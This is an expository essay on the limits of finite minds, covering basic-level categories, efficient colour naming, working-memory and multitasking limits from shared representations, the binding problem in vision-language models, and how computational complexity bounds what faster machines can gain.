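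The biggest gap in the theory is that bits measure how much an agent has learned, not how much computation that took. Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π shows how wide this gap can be. If the digit counts as a fixed fact, it has no entropy, so knowing it takes zero bits. If the digit counts as uncertain, learning it takes 3.3 bits, whether it is the tenth digit or the trillionth. A mind could therefore have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out the answer.

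*Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) partly links bits to work. An agent can follow the formula by drawing actions at random from its habits and accepting each with a probability that rises with its utility. To depart from habit by n bits, the agent has to draw at least 2ⁿ actions on average, which is 4 for 2 bits, about a thousand for 10 and about a million for 20. For such an agent, assuming a fixed amount of work per bit greatly understates the work needed for precise responses, and the best categories would be broader than the theory predicts. An agent with a better method of finding good actions might avoid this extra work.

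Finding the right habits also takes work, which Genewein and Braun acknowledge their theory leaves out. Their procedure must evaluate every action in every state. The cyclist has only 28 combinations to check, but a camera with a million black-or-white pixels has 2 to the power of a million possible states. Grau-Moya and Braun showed that an agent can instead learn its habits gradually, from one sampled situation and action at a time. In their simulation, with ten actions and five situations, the learned habits came close to the best possible ones, though agents with more capacity took longer to learn them.

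## What sets the level of detail in human concepts

If the best level of detail depends on what an agent can do and how hard it is to notice things, something must have set the level of detail in human concepts. It may be the world, if things already fall into groups of a certain size. It may also be the body, which can act on only a little of what it senses, or the size of the brain. A machine would share our world but not our body or brain, so the answer affects how far its concepts could usefully differ from ours.

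### Why people say "chair"

A kitchen chair can be called furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair, but people nearly always call it a chair. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) named this middle level the basic level. To explain this, they argued that the world has structure of its own because attributes come in clusters. For example, animals with feathers usually have wings, while animals with fur usually don't. Their argument opposed a common view at the time, that children see a continuum until adults teach them where to draw lines.

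The researchers asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects named at three levels of generality, and collected 200 descriptions of the muscle movements people make when using them. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. Other students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to confirm that the two matched. The attribute and movement figures below are averages over musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles.

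| Measure | General (furniture) | Basic (chair) | Specific (kitchen chair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in common | 1.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Movements in common | 1.7 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Time to confirm a name (milliseconds) | 591 | 535 | 659 |

Moving from the general level to the basic one adds seven attributes and 16 movements, while moving from the basic level to the specific one adds fewer than two attributes and no movements. Shapes follow the same pattern. When Rosch and colleagues averaged the outlines of two objects of the same basic kind, students named the result correctly 78% of the time. But when the two objects were different kinds of furniture, such as a chair and a bed, the students could not recognize the average as furniture unless one of the original objects was still recognizable in it.

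People also prefer this level when they are free to choose. When students named a set of pictures, almost 99% of the names they gave were basic-level names, although a separate test showed that students knew nearly all the names at other levels. Three-year-olds asked to pick the two matching pictures out of three were right 99% of the time when the match was two cats or two cars, but only 55% of the time when it was something like a car and a train.

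Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level with a measure they called cue validity. For each attribute x that the members of a category y share, take the probability that something with that attribute belongs to the category, and add these up:

CV(y) = Σ P(y | x), summed over the attributes x that members of y share.

Suppose chairs share seven attributes that nothing else has, and half of all chairs are kitchen chairs, which have one additional attribute. "Chair" scores 7, one point for each shared attribute. "Kitchen chair" scores 4.5. Its own attribute adds 1, but each of the seven chair attributes adds only 0.5, because only half the things with that attribute are kitchen chairs. "Furniture" scores 0 if its members share no attributes. The basic level is the one with the highest score, which here is "chair".

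The basic level depends on what people have learned as well as on how attributes cluster in the world. Anthropologists had found that people who live close to the land name plants at the level of oak and maple, so Rosch and colleagues expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic. But the students they tested listed 10 attributes for trees in general and an average of only 11 for maples, birches and oaks. For these city dwellers the basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird", because they had never learned the finer clusters of attributes that exist in nature.

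The level of detail also depends on the body. Rosch and colleagues pointed out that a dog smells differences no person can, and handles objects with a different body, so its world has different clusters. The world limits which categories are useful, because nobody can learn a correlation that doesn't exist, but it allows more than one level of detail.

### Naming colours

Colours are a harder test because they shade into one another. The World Color Survey asked about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* reports that the researchers showed the chips one at a time, in a fixed random order.

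A language with more colour words lets speakers be more exact, but each choice of word then takes more information. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, measured both with mutual information, as in the theory of rational inattention. Complexity is how much a word depends on the colour the speaker has in mind. Accuracy is how much the word tells a listener about the colour. An efficient language minimizes

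complexity − β × accuracy,

where β is the weight it gives to accuracy. Four colour words with sharp boundaries, all used equally often, have a complexity of 2 bits. Eleven would have 3.5 bits, and a separate word for each chip 8.4.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages come close to the best accuracy possible for their complexity, and that small changes in β account for much of the difference between languages. They report in a companion paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), that categories in the best systems split abruptly as β rises. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the account to names for animals and man-made things.

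This is good evidence that human categories are efficient, but not that they have the best level of detail. The efficient systems form a Pareto frontier, and languages lie at different points along it. A language with few colour words and one with many can both be nearly optimal. Each language's β comes from its own colour words, so it describes how much detail the speakers want, but not why.

The level of detail varies a great deal between communities. The Hadza are a people of northern Tanzania, many of whom live by hunting and gathering. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average Hadza speaker named only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles (51%), and that "don't know" was the most common answer. Somali speakers named 88% of the tiles. People probably name the colours they have reason to talk about, since differences in eyes or brain size can't plausibly explain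 the gap. Yet when a Hadza speaker gave several tiles the same name, 74% of these groups fell within one of the colour categories common around the world. Communities can therefore divide colours in similar places even when they differ in how finely they divide them.

Neural networks can develop similar colour-naming systems. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks on a game in which one had to communicate a colour to another. The networks' codes were about as accurate and complex as human colour-naming systems, but this depended on their having to use separate symbols, like words. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the efficiency comes from this kind of communication and not from human biology. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and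 communication explains efficient color naming systems*, produced human-like systems most clearly when networks both communicated and learned the code from earlier networks.

Such experiments can still build in human colour perception. The agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* received colours as CIELAB coordinates, which engineers designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. An agent that saw ultraviolet light might draw the boundaries between colours elsewhere. The results therefore show that human-like colour categories don't require a human brain, but they are weaker evidence about whether those categories require human senses.

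### Maps that leave things out

Names change over generations, but people can change what they represent within seconds. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a planner first chooses which parts of a problem to think about and then plans as if nothing else existed. If c is the set of things the planner includes and π_c is the best plan given that set, the value of the representation is

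VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real situation and |c| is the number of things in the set. Suppose each wasted step in a maze loses one point. An obstacle that would force a three-step detour if the planner forgot it is worth including, while an obstacle in a far corner is not. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to overtaking, where a driver who thinks only about the car in front may hit one in the passing lane.

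Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers split the 84 obstacles by whether the formula would include them, and again by whether their average rating was high or low. The two splits had a correlation of 0.52.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply notice whatever lies near their path. They designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but crucial for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. The formula predicted their memory even when the analysis included ten other explanations, based on visual cues and other methods of planning. Removing the formula worsened the fit more than removing any other explanation.

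A correlation of 0.52 is too weak to support Ho and colleagues' conclusion that people "optimally balance" simplicity and usefulness, and memory is only indirect evidence of what someone thought about while planning. They also don't explain how people find a good simplification. Seven obstacles can be combined into 128 sets, and comparing them all would take far more work than planning with all seven. But the experiments are good evidence that people adjust the level of detail to the task, which they couldn't do if the brain fixed that level permanently.

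### The argument from the body

The body is one reason to keep these maps simple. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram estimates that a human brain receives signals from a few million sensors, mostly in the eyes and skin. A few times a second, it decides how to use the few hundred muscles it controls. An animal can't walk in two directions at once, so it has to reduce everything it senses to one course of action.

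We can put a rough number on the bottleneck. Actions can't depend on more information about the world than they contain, so

I(W; A) ≤ H(A).

Suppose a person sets each of 300 muscles to one of eight strengths three times a second. Her movements then contain at most 2,700 bits a second. If each of her three million sensors supplies one bit three times a second, her senses take in 9 million bits a second. At least 99.97% of that input cannot affect what she does at that moment.

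She also has little time. In the picture test, people took 124 milliseconds longer to confirm a specific name than a basic one, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than three metres in that time. A driver about to hit a truck doesn't need to know its model. She can also correct mistakes as she goes. Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, regards the mind as a continuing interaction with the world rather than a calculation that ends in an answer. A driver who can see her car drifting and steer back doesn't have to predict its path to the centimetre.

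*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) makes the argument more formally. Bennett calls the part of the world in which a system's thinking takes place, such as a body or a computer, its "abstraction layer". Even the best learner can choose only among the behaviours that its layer can express, so the layer limits its intelligence. Bennett suggests that making a person more intelligent would probably not make them a better driver. He offers no data for this intuition, and his proof about the best way to learn assumes that every possible task is equally likely. His main point, that the layer limits intelligence, doesn't need that assumption, and it implies that a different body or computer could raise the limit.

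Fine detail can be useful even when the output is narrow. A radiologist may have to answer only yes or no, which is one bit, but the answer can depend on a shadow a few millimetres wide. She can't know in advance which part of the image matters, so she has to be able to see fine detail everywhere. A narrow output also matters less when there is no hurry. A physicist who types slowly can still write down a theory of quarks. The argument that a narrow output makes fine detail useless is therefore strong for fast physical action, such as driving or catching, but weak for science or mathematics.

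### Other bodies, other levels

Even for physical action, the useful level of detail depends on the body. Wolfram asks what we would notice if we smelled better than we saw. Smell has perhaps several hundred dimensions, compared with three for human colour vision, and smells travel on moving air, whereas light travels in straight lines. The geometry of solid things would matter less to an animal that relied mainly on smell. A creature that sensed mainly fluid flow might have little use for the idea of an object.

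The brain's speed also affects the level of detail. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so to a person everything in a room seems to appear at once. If a brain ran a million times faster, what takes ours a millisecond would take it a nanosecond, and light from a wall three metres away would take ten nanoseconds to reach it. Wolfram adds that this brain would register single photons. A mind with sensors spread across a city would find other regularities, and might need a bigger brain to keep track of them.

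The useful level of detail also depends on what is being controlled. According to Wolfram, people could fly helicopters but couldn't fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers took over most of the control. The pilot now thinks about going up or left, while the controller sets the speed of each rotor, a detail that would only get in the pilot's way.

These are mostly thought experiments, but they follow from the same reasoning as the argument from the body. That argument can therefore support the ancestral reading but not the embodied one.

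### Wolfram on bigger brains

Wolfram's own answer gives brain size a larger role. He starts from the difficulty of prediction. Some systems have shortcuts that make them easy to predict. For example, we can work out that a clock will show four o'clock a million hours after noon without counting each hour. But other systems seem to have no shortcut, such as some in which a rule colours each square in a row black or white according to the three squares above it. Wolfram holds that for some of these rules, the only general way to find the thousandth row is to work out every row before it. He calls this computational irreducibility and thinks it is very common in the world.

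He thinks brains can cope because every irreducible system also contains endlessly many regular features that people can predict without following each step. He calls these features pockets of reducibility. For example, nobody can follow every air molecule in a tyre, but the pressure obeys a simple law. A concept such as "rock" captures one of these pockets, and science advances by finding more.

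Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram asks whether that number reflects the size of our brains. Artificial neural networks can easily have millions of internal clusters that work somewhat like concepts, most of which have no name in any human language. He expects a bigger brain to hold more concepts and track more features of a scene. Its language could use one word where we need a phrase, as technical jargon does. That would make communication faster, but the words would take longer to learn and slight differences in meaning would be harder to express. Larger working memory would also allow more deeply nested sentences, but a brain with more data to process would probably take longer to decide.

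Wolfram also expects bigger brains to form more abstract concepts. People group lions and tigers as big cats, then build further concepts on such groups, as mathematicians go from numbers to functions to spaces of functions. A bigger brain could add more levels and connect distant fields that no single person has time to learn. But no finite brain could follow every path, because irreducibility returns at each level. He also thinks that adding neurons alone would leave a brain with a single stream of thought. Following several streams at once would take a different design.

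Wolfram presents this as exploration, and the evidence for it is thin. He compares people with cats, which have far fewer neurons and no language like ours, but the pilot whale shows that neuron count is a poor guide. A vocabulary of 30,000 words doesn't show that human memory is full either, since specialists learn thousands of extra terms and 30,000 words can form 900 million ordered pairs, many of which, like "black cat", name a finer category. Wolfram also says that we have the words we need for what we care about. That agrees with the colour studies and makes purpose a better explanation than brain size for the number of words we have now.

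His prediction about larger brains could still be right, because finer distinctions become worthwhile when they take less effort. Irreducibility wouldn't prevent this, because it rules out shortcuts for some questions but doesn't determine how many useful regularities a mind can hold.

### Several levels in one head

Experts depart from the usual human level of detail, which we wouldn't expect if that level were a single balanced compromise. One of the students in Rosch's experiments had been an airplane mechanic. Most students listed a few attributes that all planes share, but he had long lists for different types, used different movements on their engines and pictured planes from below. The chair example shows why this would change his basic level. For a dealer who knew five attributes peculiar to kitchen chairs, instead of one, that category's score would rise from 4.5 to 8.5, above the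 7 for "chair".

Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested experts more systematically. In their own field, experts used specific names as often as basic ones and recognized things equally quickly at both levels. But a bird expert who can tell sparrows apart at a glance may still see a car only as "a car". Training can therefore remove the delay that Rosch and colleagues measured in recognizing things at the specific level, without a bigger brain or a different body.

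There is probably a limit to how fine basic categories can get. The mechanic regarded single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas as much the same, and Rosch and colleagues argued that every set of objects has a level below which finer categories add too few new attributes to be basic. But the objects set that limit, and it is well below the level most people use. The mechanic could also list what all planes have in common, as a passenger would, so he still had the coarser level after gaining the finer one.

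Science extends the range of levels much further. A chemist can think about a molecule, a flask and the atmosphere in the same day. People seem to have a set of levels and some skill in choosing among them, which is a better design than any single compromise level.

A defender of the compromise can reply that instruments and training only translate distant things back to the human scale. Astronomers turn radio signals into images, and chemists picture molecules as balls and sticks. Wolfram's experience supports this. He says he thinks about highly abstract ideas by analogy with concrete ones, and that people usually need months or years to get used to one level of abstraction before they can use the next. He suspects that combinators, a notation that reduces all of computation to a few symbols, are too abstract for any brain-like system to think in directly.

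The reply is right about the form of much human thought, but translated ideas can still be about things beyond the human scale. A radio map shows where a galaxy's gas is, even though nobody can see radio waves, and the chemist's predictions can be correct even though molecules aren't balls and sticks. Whether some ideas resist all translation is a separate question, but even when translation is possible, it takes time and loses detail, as when a chart reduces a thousand measurements to a few lines a person can take in at once. A mind that could use the thousand measurements directly would avoid that loss. The need to translate is therefore evidence of a human bottleneck, and it gives no reason to think that other minds must share it.

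## Why people hold few things in mind at once

A chart with a few lines suits people because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. *Artificial Stupidity* describes a classic article in which the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory holds about seven items, give or take two. People can tell at a glance that there are three cups on a table, but they have to start counting somewhere between four and six objects.

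People are even more limited in how many demanding tasks they can do at once. Most people can walk and talk at once, but they can't plan a grocery list while doing long multiplication. Psychologists study this by giving someone two quick tasks and signaling the second soon after the first. The shorter the gap between signals, the longer the second response takes, as if the second task had to wait for the first. A machine would share these limits if they come from something every capable mind needs, but not if they come from the details of human brains.

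### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act at about 10 bits a second. From existing records and measurements, Zheng and Meister worked out how many different results a person could have produced in the time each activity took, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. For example, an expert typist hits about 10 keys a second. Each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

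| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 600 bits | 1 minute | 10 |
| Memorizing a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorizing random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

The last three rows, which are for champions, also show that the limit of about seven items does not apply to everything a trained person can remember. The card champion recalled all 52 cards in order after a delay of several minutes.

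Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate, because people who solve the cube blindfolded take about as long to memorize it as to solve it. The senses don't limit the rate either. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and behaviour uses roughly one bit in every 100 million. Zheng and Meister point out that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that people have the illusion of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail because they can look at any part of it whenever they want to.

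The exact figure is less certain than the title suggests. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. People in a conversation have to listen about as fast as they talk, so some of the spread probably comes from different ways of counting bits.

Critics also object that the figure leaves out some of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The figure counts the solver's choice among a few possible turns, but not the precise control of many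 muscles needed to carry it out. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people plan faster internally than their behaviour reveals.

The rate also leaves out the thinking behind each choice. Suppose a chess player thinks hard for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 moves that had seemed equally likely. She has produced 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than 0.01 bits a second. We can therefore learn little from a low rate of choices about how well someone reasons, and we can't conclude from it that human reasoning is close to a ceiling.

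The pace of human choices may suit the human body. Jiang describes evidence that brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals with brains of very different sizes. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help to set these frequencies, because the basic proteins in muscle are similar in all mammals and the brain's commands have to reach the muscles at the right moment. This is still speculative, but if it is correct, a robot with faster motors would not need to keep the human pace.

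### What happens when tasks share a code

One traditional explanation for why people do only one demanding task at a time is that the brain has a central processor that can handle only one. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, object that this assumes the limit instead of explaining it. The brain can combine hundreds of visual features at once, and the traditional explanation doesn't show why it would have only one processor for demanding tasks.

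One explanation for this limit is that tasks use shared representations, where one internal code serves several tasks or objects. Suppose someone sees the word "green" printed in red ink. She can read the word aloud or name the ink's colour. Reading uses her code for words and naming uses her code for colours, but both use the same code for speech. She can't do both at once because she would have to say "green" and "red" at the same time.

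Now she learns a third task: pointing to a green or red button according to the word. She can learn it quickly by connecting her existing code for words to her hand, because she already knows how to recognize the words. But if she tries to point according to the word while naming the ink aloud, she has to activate the code for words, which also has a strong connection to speech. The word "green" then competes with "red", even though pointing uses her hand and naming uses her voice.

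She could avoid this by learning a second code for words and using it only for pointing. This would take longer, because she would have to learn to recognize the words again, and later improvements in her reading would not automatically improve her pointing. Sharing codes makes learning faster and helps people apply what they know to new tasks, but it prevents them from doing some of those tasks at the same time. On this account, people cope with interference through attention, which lets one task use a shared code while the others wait.

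Musslick and Cohen apply the same reasoning to working memory. In one model they describe, each picture activates its own group of cells, and a shared pool of cells keeps that activity going after the picture disappears. The pool's connections are random, which lets it keep any picture active, but two pictures use some of the same cells and can disrupt each other. As a result, the model can hold only a few pictures at once, even though it has no fixed number of slots.

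When people must do tasks one at a time, focusing too strongly on one can also be a disadvantage. Musslick and Cohen describe simulations in which activating one task more strongly protected it from distraction but slowed switching to another. The more often the simulated environment required a switch, the weaker the optimal focus was.

The effects of practice support the theory. When people practise two tasks together, the delay on the second one shrinks and sometimes disappears, and brain-imaging studies link the improvement to greater separation between the tasks' codes. Defenders of a central processor can reply that practice merges the two tasks into one. Musslick and Cohen acknowledged that they knew of no direct test of a key prediction, that new tasks interfere with each other to the extent that they share codes. Their theory plausibly explains the human limit, but it was not firmly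 established when they wrote.

### Two coloured shapes

Sharing codes can also make a mind confuse objects. Suppose a mind has one code for each colour and one for each shape, and it sees a red square and a green circle. The codes for red, green, square and circle all become active. But a green square and a red circle would activate the same four codes, so the mind can't tell the two scenes apart. Working out which features belong together is called the binding problem.

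A mind could keep track of which colour belongs to which shape by using a separate code for every combination. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 codes, compared with 20 if each colour and each shape had its own code. Adding ten sizes raises the numbers to 1,000 and 30. The mind would also have to learn about each combination separately, so knowing about purple squares and yellow triangles would not help it recognize its first purple triangle.

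The other solution is to look at one object at a time. If only red and square are active, they must belong to the same object. People seem to do this when they have time. When they have to answer very quickly, or their attention is overloaded, they sometimes report a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle.

### Why a larger network gains so little

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2020) argue in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* that having more neurons increases the number of tasks a brain can run at once without conflicts by much less than one would expect. They treat each task as a link from one kind of input to one kind of response, such as from words to speech. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or a response. They also conflict if a third task links the input of one to the response of the other.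 For example, pointing in response to a word conflicts with naming the color of its ink, because reading aloud links words to speech.

Suppose 20% of all possible links exist, and someone attempts k tasks whose inputs and responses are all different. For every pair of tasks, two other links could cause a conflict, one in each direction. The chance that none of these links exists is

0.8^(k(k − 1)),

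which is 64% for two tasks, 26% for three and 7% for four. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. If the person succeeds only when no tasks conflict, she completes 1.28 tasks on average by attempting two, but only 0.79 by attempting three.

She can do more at once when there is less sharing. The best number to attempt is three if 5% of the links exist and seven if 1% exist. So sharing has to fall to a twentieth of its original level to raise the best number from two to seven.

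Petri and colleagues tested their theory by training 400 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks. Accuracy dropped when a network had to do more tasks at once than the theory predicted it could. They also found that the largest set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the size of the network, but exactly those tasks rarely come up together. When tasks come up at random, the average number a network can do at once hardly depends on its size.

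This result assumes that the proportion of links stays the same as the network grows, which a designer could change. If each input has links to five of 25 responses, 20% of the possible links exist. If each still has five links in a network with 500 responses, only 1% exist, so the best number of tasks rises from two to seven. Capacity therefore grows only 3.5 times when the number of responses grows 20 times. Petri and colleagues likewise found that capacity depends only weakly on size when each task conflicts with a fixed number of others. Increasing size alone is an inefficient way to add capacity, but the theory doesn't imply that every mind must have the same limit as humans.

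### Seeing a resemblance and telling things apart

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives a related trade-off within a single code. Suppose a mind remembers two colours, chosen at random from a colour wheel, and then sees a third. In the similarity test, the mind has to say which of the first two is closer to the third. In the identification test, the third colour matches one of the first two, and the mind has to say which.

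In the simplest version of the theory, the mind treats two colours as alike if they are within a certain distance of each other and detects no resemblance otherwise. If this leaves a tie, it guesses. Let b be the chance that two random colours count as alike. In the identification test, the mind has to guess only when the other colour also counts as alike, so it is right with probability

1 − b/2.

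In the similarity test, it knows the answer when exactly one of the two colours counts as alike, which has probability 2b(1 − b), and guesses otherwise. It is therefore right with probability

½ + b(1 − b).

A mind that counts almost nothing as alike identifies colours perfectly but judges similarity no better than chance. At b = 0.1, it gets 95% of identifications and 59% of similarity judgments right. Its similarity judgments are most accurate at b = 0.5, where it gets 75% right on both tasks.

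Remembering more colours makes identification harder. With n colours, the chance of being right is

(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb).

At b = 0.5, the chance of success falls to 47% for four colours and 25% for eight. When n is large, doubling the number of colours roughly halves it. At b = 0.1, the mind would still be right 71% of the time with eight colours. Nurisso and colleagues report that the same limits appear in trained neural networks, including some that process both pictures and text.

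The trade-off applies to a single code with limited precision. As Nurisso and colleagues point out, a mind that could measure similarity perfectly could approach 100% on both tests. No finite mind is perfectly precise, but some are more precise than others, and treating similarity as all or nothing is especially crude. The formulas also assume that the mind uses the same code for both tests, but a mind can have several codes. A mind with a fine code for identification and a broad one for similarity could score nearly 100% on identification and 75% on similarity, if it had room for both.

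### Models that mix up objects

Vision-language models, which are AI systems that process both pictures and text, can describe complicated photographs, yet some of them fail at tasks that a child finds easy. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to see whether the binding problem could explain this.

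In one test, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among red circles. They were always right, even with 50 other objects, because nothing else was green. In another, they had to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. With five objects they were right about 90% of the time, but their accuracy dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, since adding objects made no difference in the first test.

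The models were also good at counting up to about five objects and much worse from six onward, which is close to the limit for people counting at a glance. They did best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. When they described scenes, they made the most errors where the features of different objects were easiest to recombine. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could report a yellow X.

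Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, use shared codes for features and so have the same problem. The pattern of errors fits this explanation better than it fits a general weakness at vision. But much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined the internal workings of smaller models. In one, objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar codes, as the theory predicts, and the model's attention went mostly to objects that shared a feature with the target. They then trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to first write down the position, colour and shape of each object in turn.

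Both versions learned to count up to ten objects. When the pictures had 11 to 15 objects, the version that listed the objects still did well, but the accuracy of the version that answered directly fell to zero for the larger counts. A separate model that already counted by listing the objects seemed to keep track of its place. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, it continued from the later object and skipped those in between.

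This is good evidence that a machine can solve the binding problem by taking objects one at a time while still using shared codes. It is weaker evidence about practical use, because both versions struggled to count objects in real photographs, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that their training method would work for a broad range of tasks. Their models were small, with at most about 12 billion adjustable connections, so the results don't show how often the largest models of 2026 make such errors. Cohen co-authored all five of the works on shared codes described here, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

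### How a different mind could get around the limit

Any mind that learns quickly by reusing what it knows will probably use some of the same codes for different tasks, and it will have to keep those uses from interfering with each other. This makes interference a better candidate for a limit on every finite mind than the energy needs of neurons. But the theory doesn't imply that the limit must be seven items or one demanding task. Those numbers depend on how much the tasks share, how precise the codes are and how many codes the mind can support.

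The best amount of sharing can also differ between people and machines. Suppose someone can learn two tasks in 10 hours with a shared code or in 50 hours with separate codes, and that separate codes would save her half an hour a day by letting her do both tasks at once. She would need 80 days to make up the extra 40 hours of learning, so if she expects to use the skill for only a month, she should use the shared code. A machine that ran as 1,000 copies, all using the same training, would make up the 40 hours on the first day. Musslick and Cohen may therefore be right that sharing is a good tradeoff for people, even if a machine should give many more tasks their own codes.

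Copies also help even if the codes within each mind are not separated. One person can plan a grocery list while another does long multiplication because they have separate brains, and two copies of a program can split the tasks the same way. Either pair would still have to combine their results if one task depended on the other.

A mind that must relate many things to each other can take them in turn and write down what it finds, but this takes time. People do it with pencil and paper, and the model that listed objects did it with its own text. Ten objects make 45 pairs, which a person comparing two pairs a second could finish in about 23 seconds. A thousand objects make 499,500 pairs, and the same person would need almost three days without a break. A machine a million times faster would need a quarter of a second, even if it could hold only two objects in mind at once.

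## Problems that are hard for every finite mind

A fast machine can easily compare every pair among a thousand objects, because the number of pairs grows only as the square of the number of objects. On other problems, the work grows so steeply that a machine a million times faster would do little better. Some writers conclude from this that no mind could be much better at reasoning than people are.

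### What a faster machine gains

Suppose a caterer must choose which of 60 dishes to serve. Each of 250 guests names three conditions, such as "soup, or no fish, or cake", and will be happy if at least one holds. The caterer wants a menu that pleases everyone. Each extra dish doubles the number of menus, so n dishes make 2ⁿ menus. A computer that checks a billion menus a second would need about 37 years to try every menu for 60 dishes, and 40 trillion years for 100.

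If a machine can check N menus in the time available, it can handle log₂ N dishes. A machine k times as fast can handle

log₂(kN) = log₂ N + log₂ k.

A machine that is a thousand times faster can therefore handle about ten more dishes, and one that is a million times faster can handle about twenty more. The table gives the largest problem a machine can finish in one day, for three ways the work might grow.

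| Steps needed for n items | A billion steps a second | A thousand times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 9.3 million | 294 million | 9.3 billion |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 56 | 66 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 122 | 148 | 174 |

The last row represents a cleverer method. Computer scientists have found methods for problems like the caterer's in which the work grows at about this rate. With such a method, the slowest machine in the table can handle nearly twice as many dishes as the fastest machine can by trying every menu. So the arithmetic limits the gains from speed alone much more than the gains from a better way of thinking.

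### What is proved and what is only believed

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution that quickly. The caterer's problem, which computer scientists call 3-SAT, is in NP because she can quickly check any proposed menu against the guest list.

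A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If P differs from NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved, then no fast method exists for either problem.

The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT. It rules out any method that takes 2 to the power of √n steps. Such a method would be too slow to put 3-SAT in P, but it could handle over 2,100 dishes in a day, compared with 46 for exhaustive search. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the new method is too slow to settle whether P differs from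 NP. Software has checked OpenAI's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the software confirmed a result slightly weaker than the published one, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

Outside experts had not finished reviewing the proofs by the end of October, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls them "candidate refutations". If the proofs are correct, hundreds of studies relied on a limit that does not exist. Impagliazzo, who is helping to organize the review, expects almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

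Some problems are proved to be hard without assuming any unproven conjecture. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) notes that chess, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete, and mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

### Questions no program can always answer

More time does not help with undecidable problems, for which no program gives the right answer in every case. For example, suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop. A general method for telling which programs stop would settle this question and many others in mathematics, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method.

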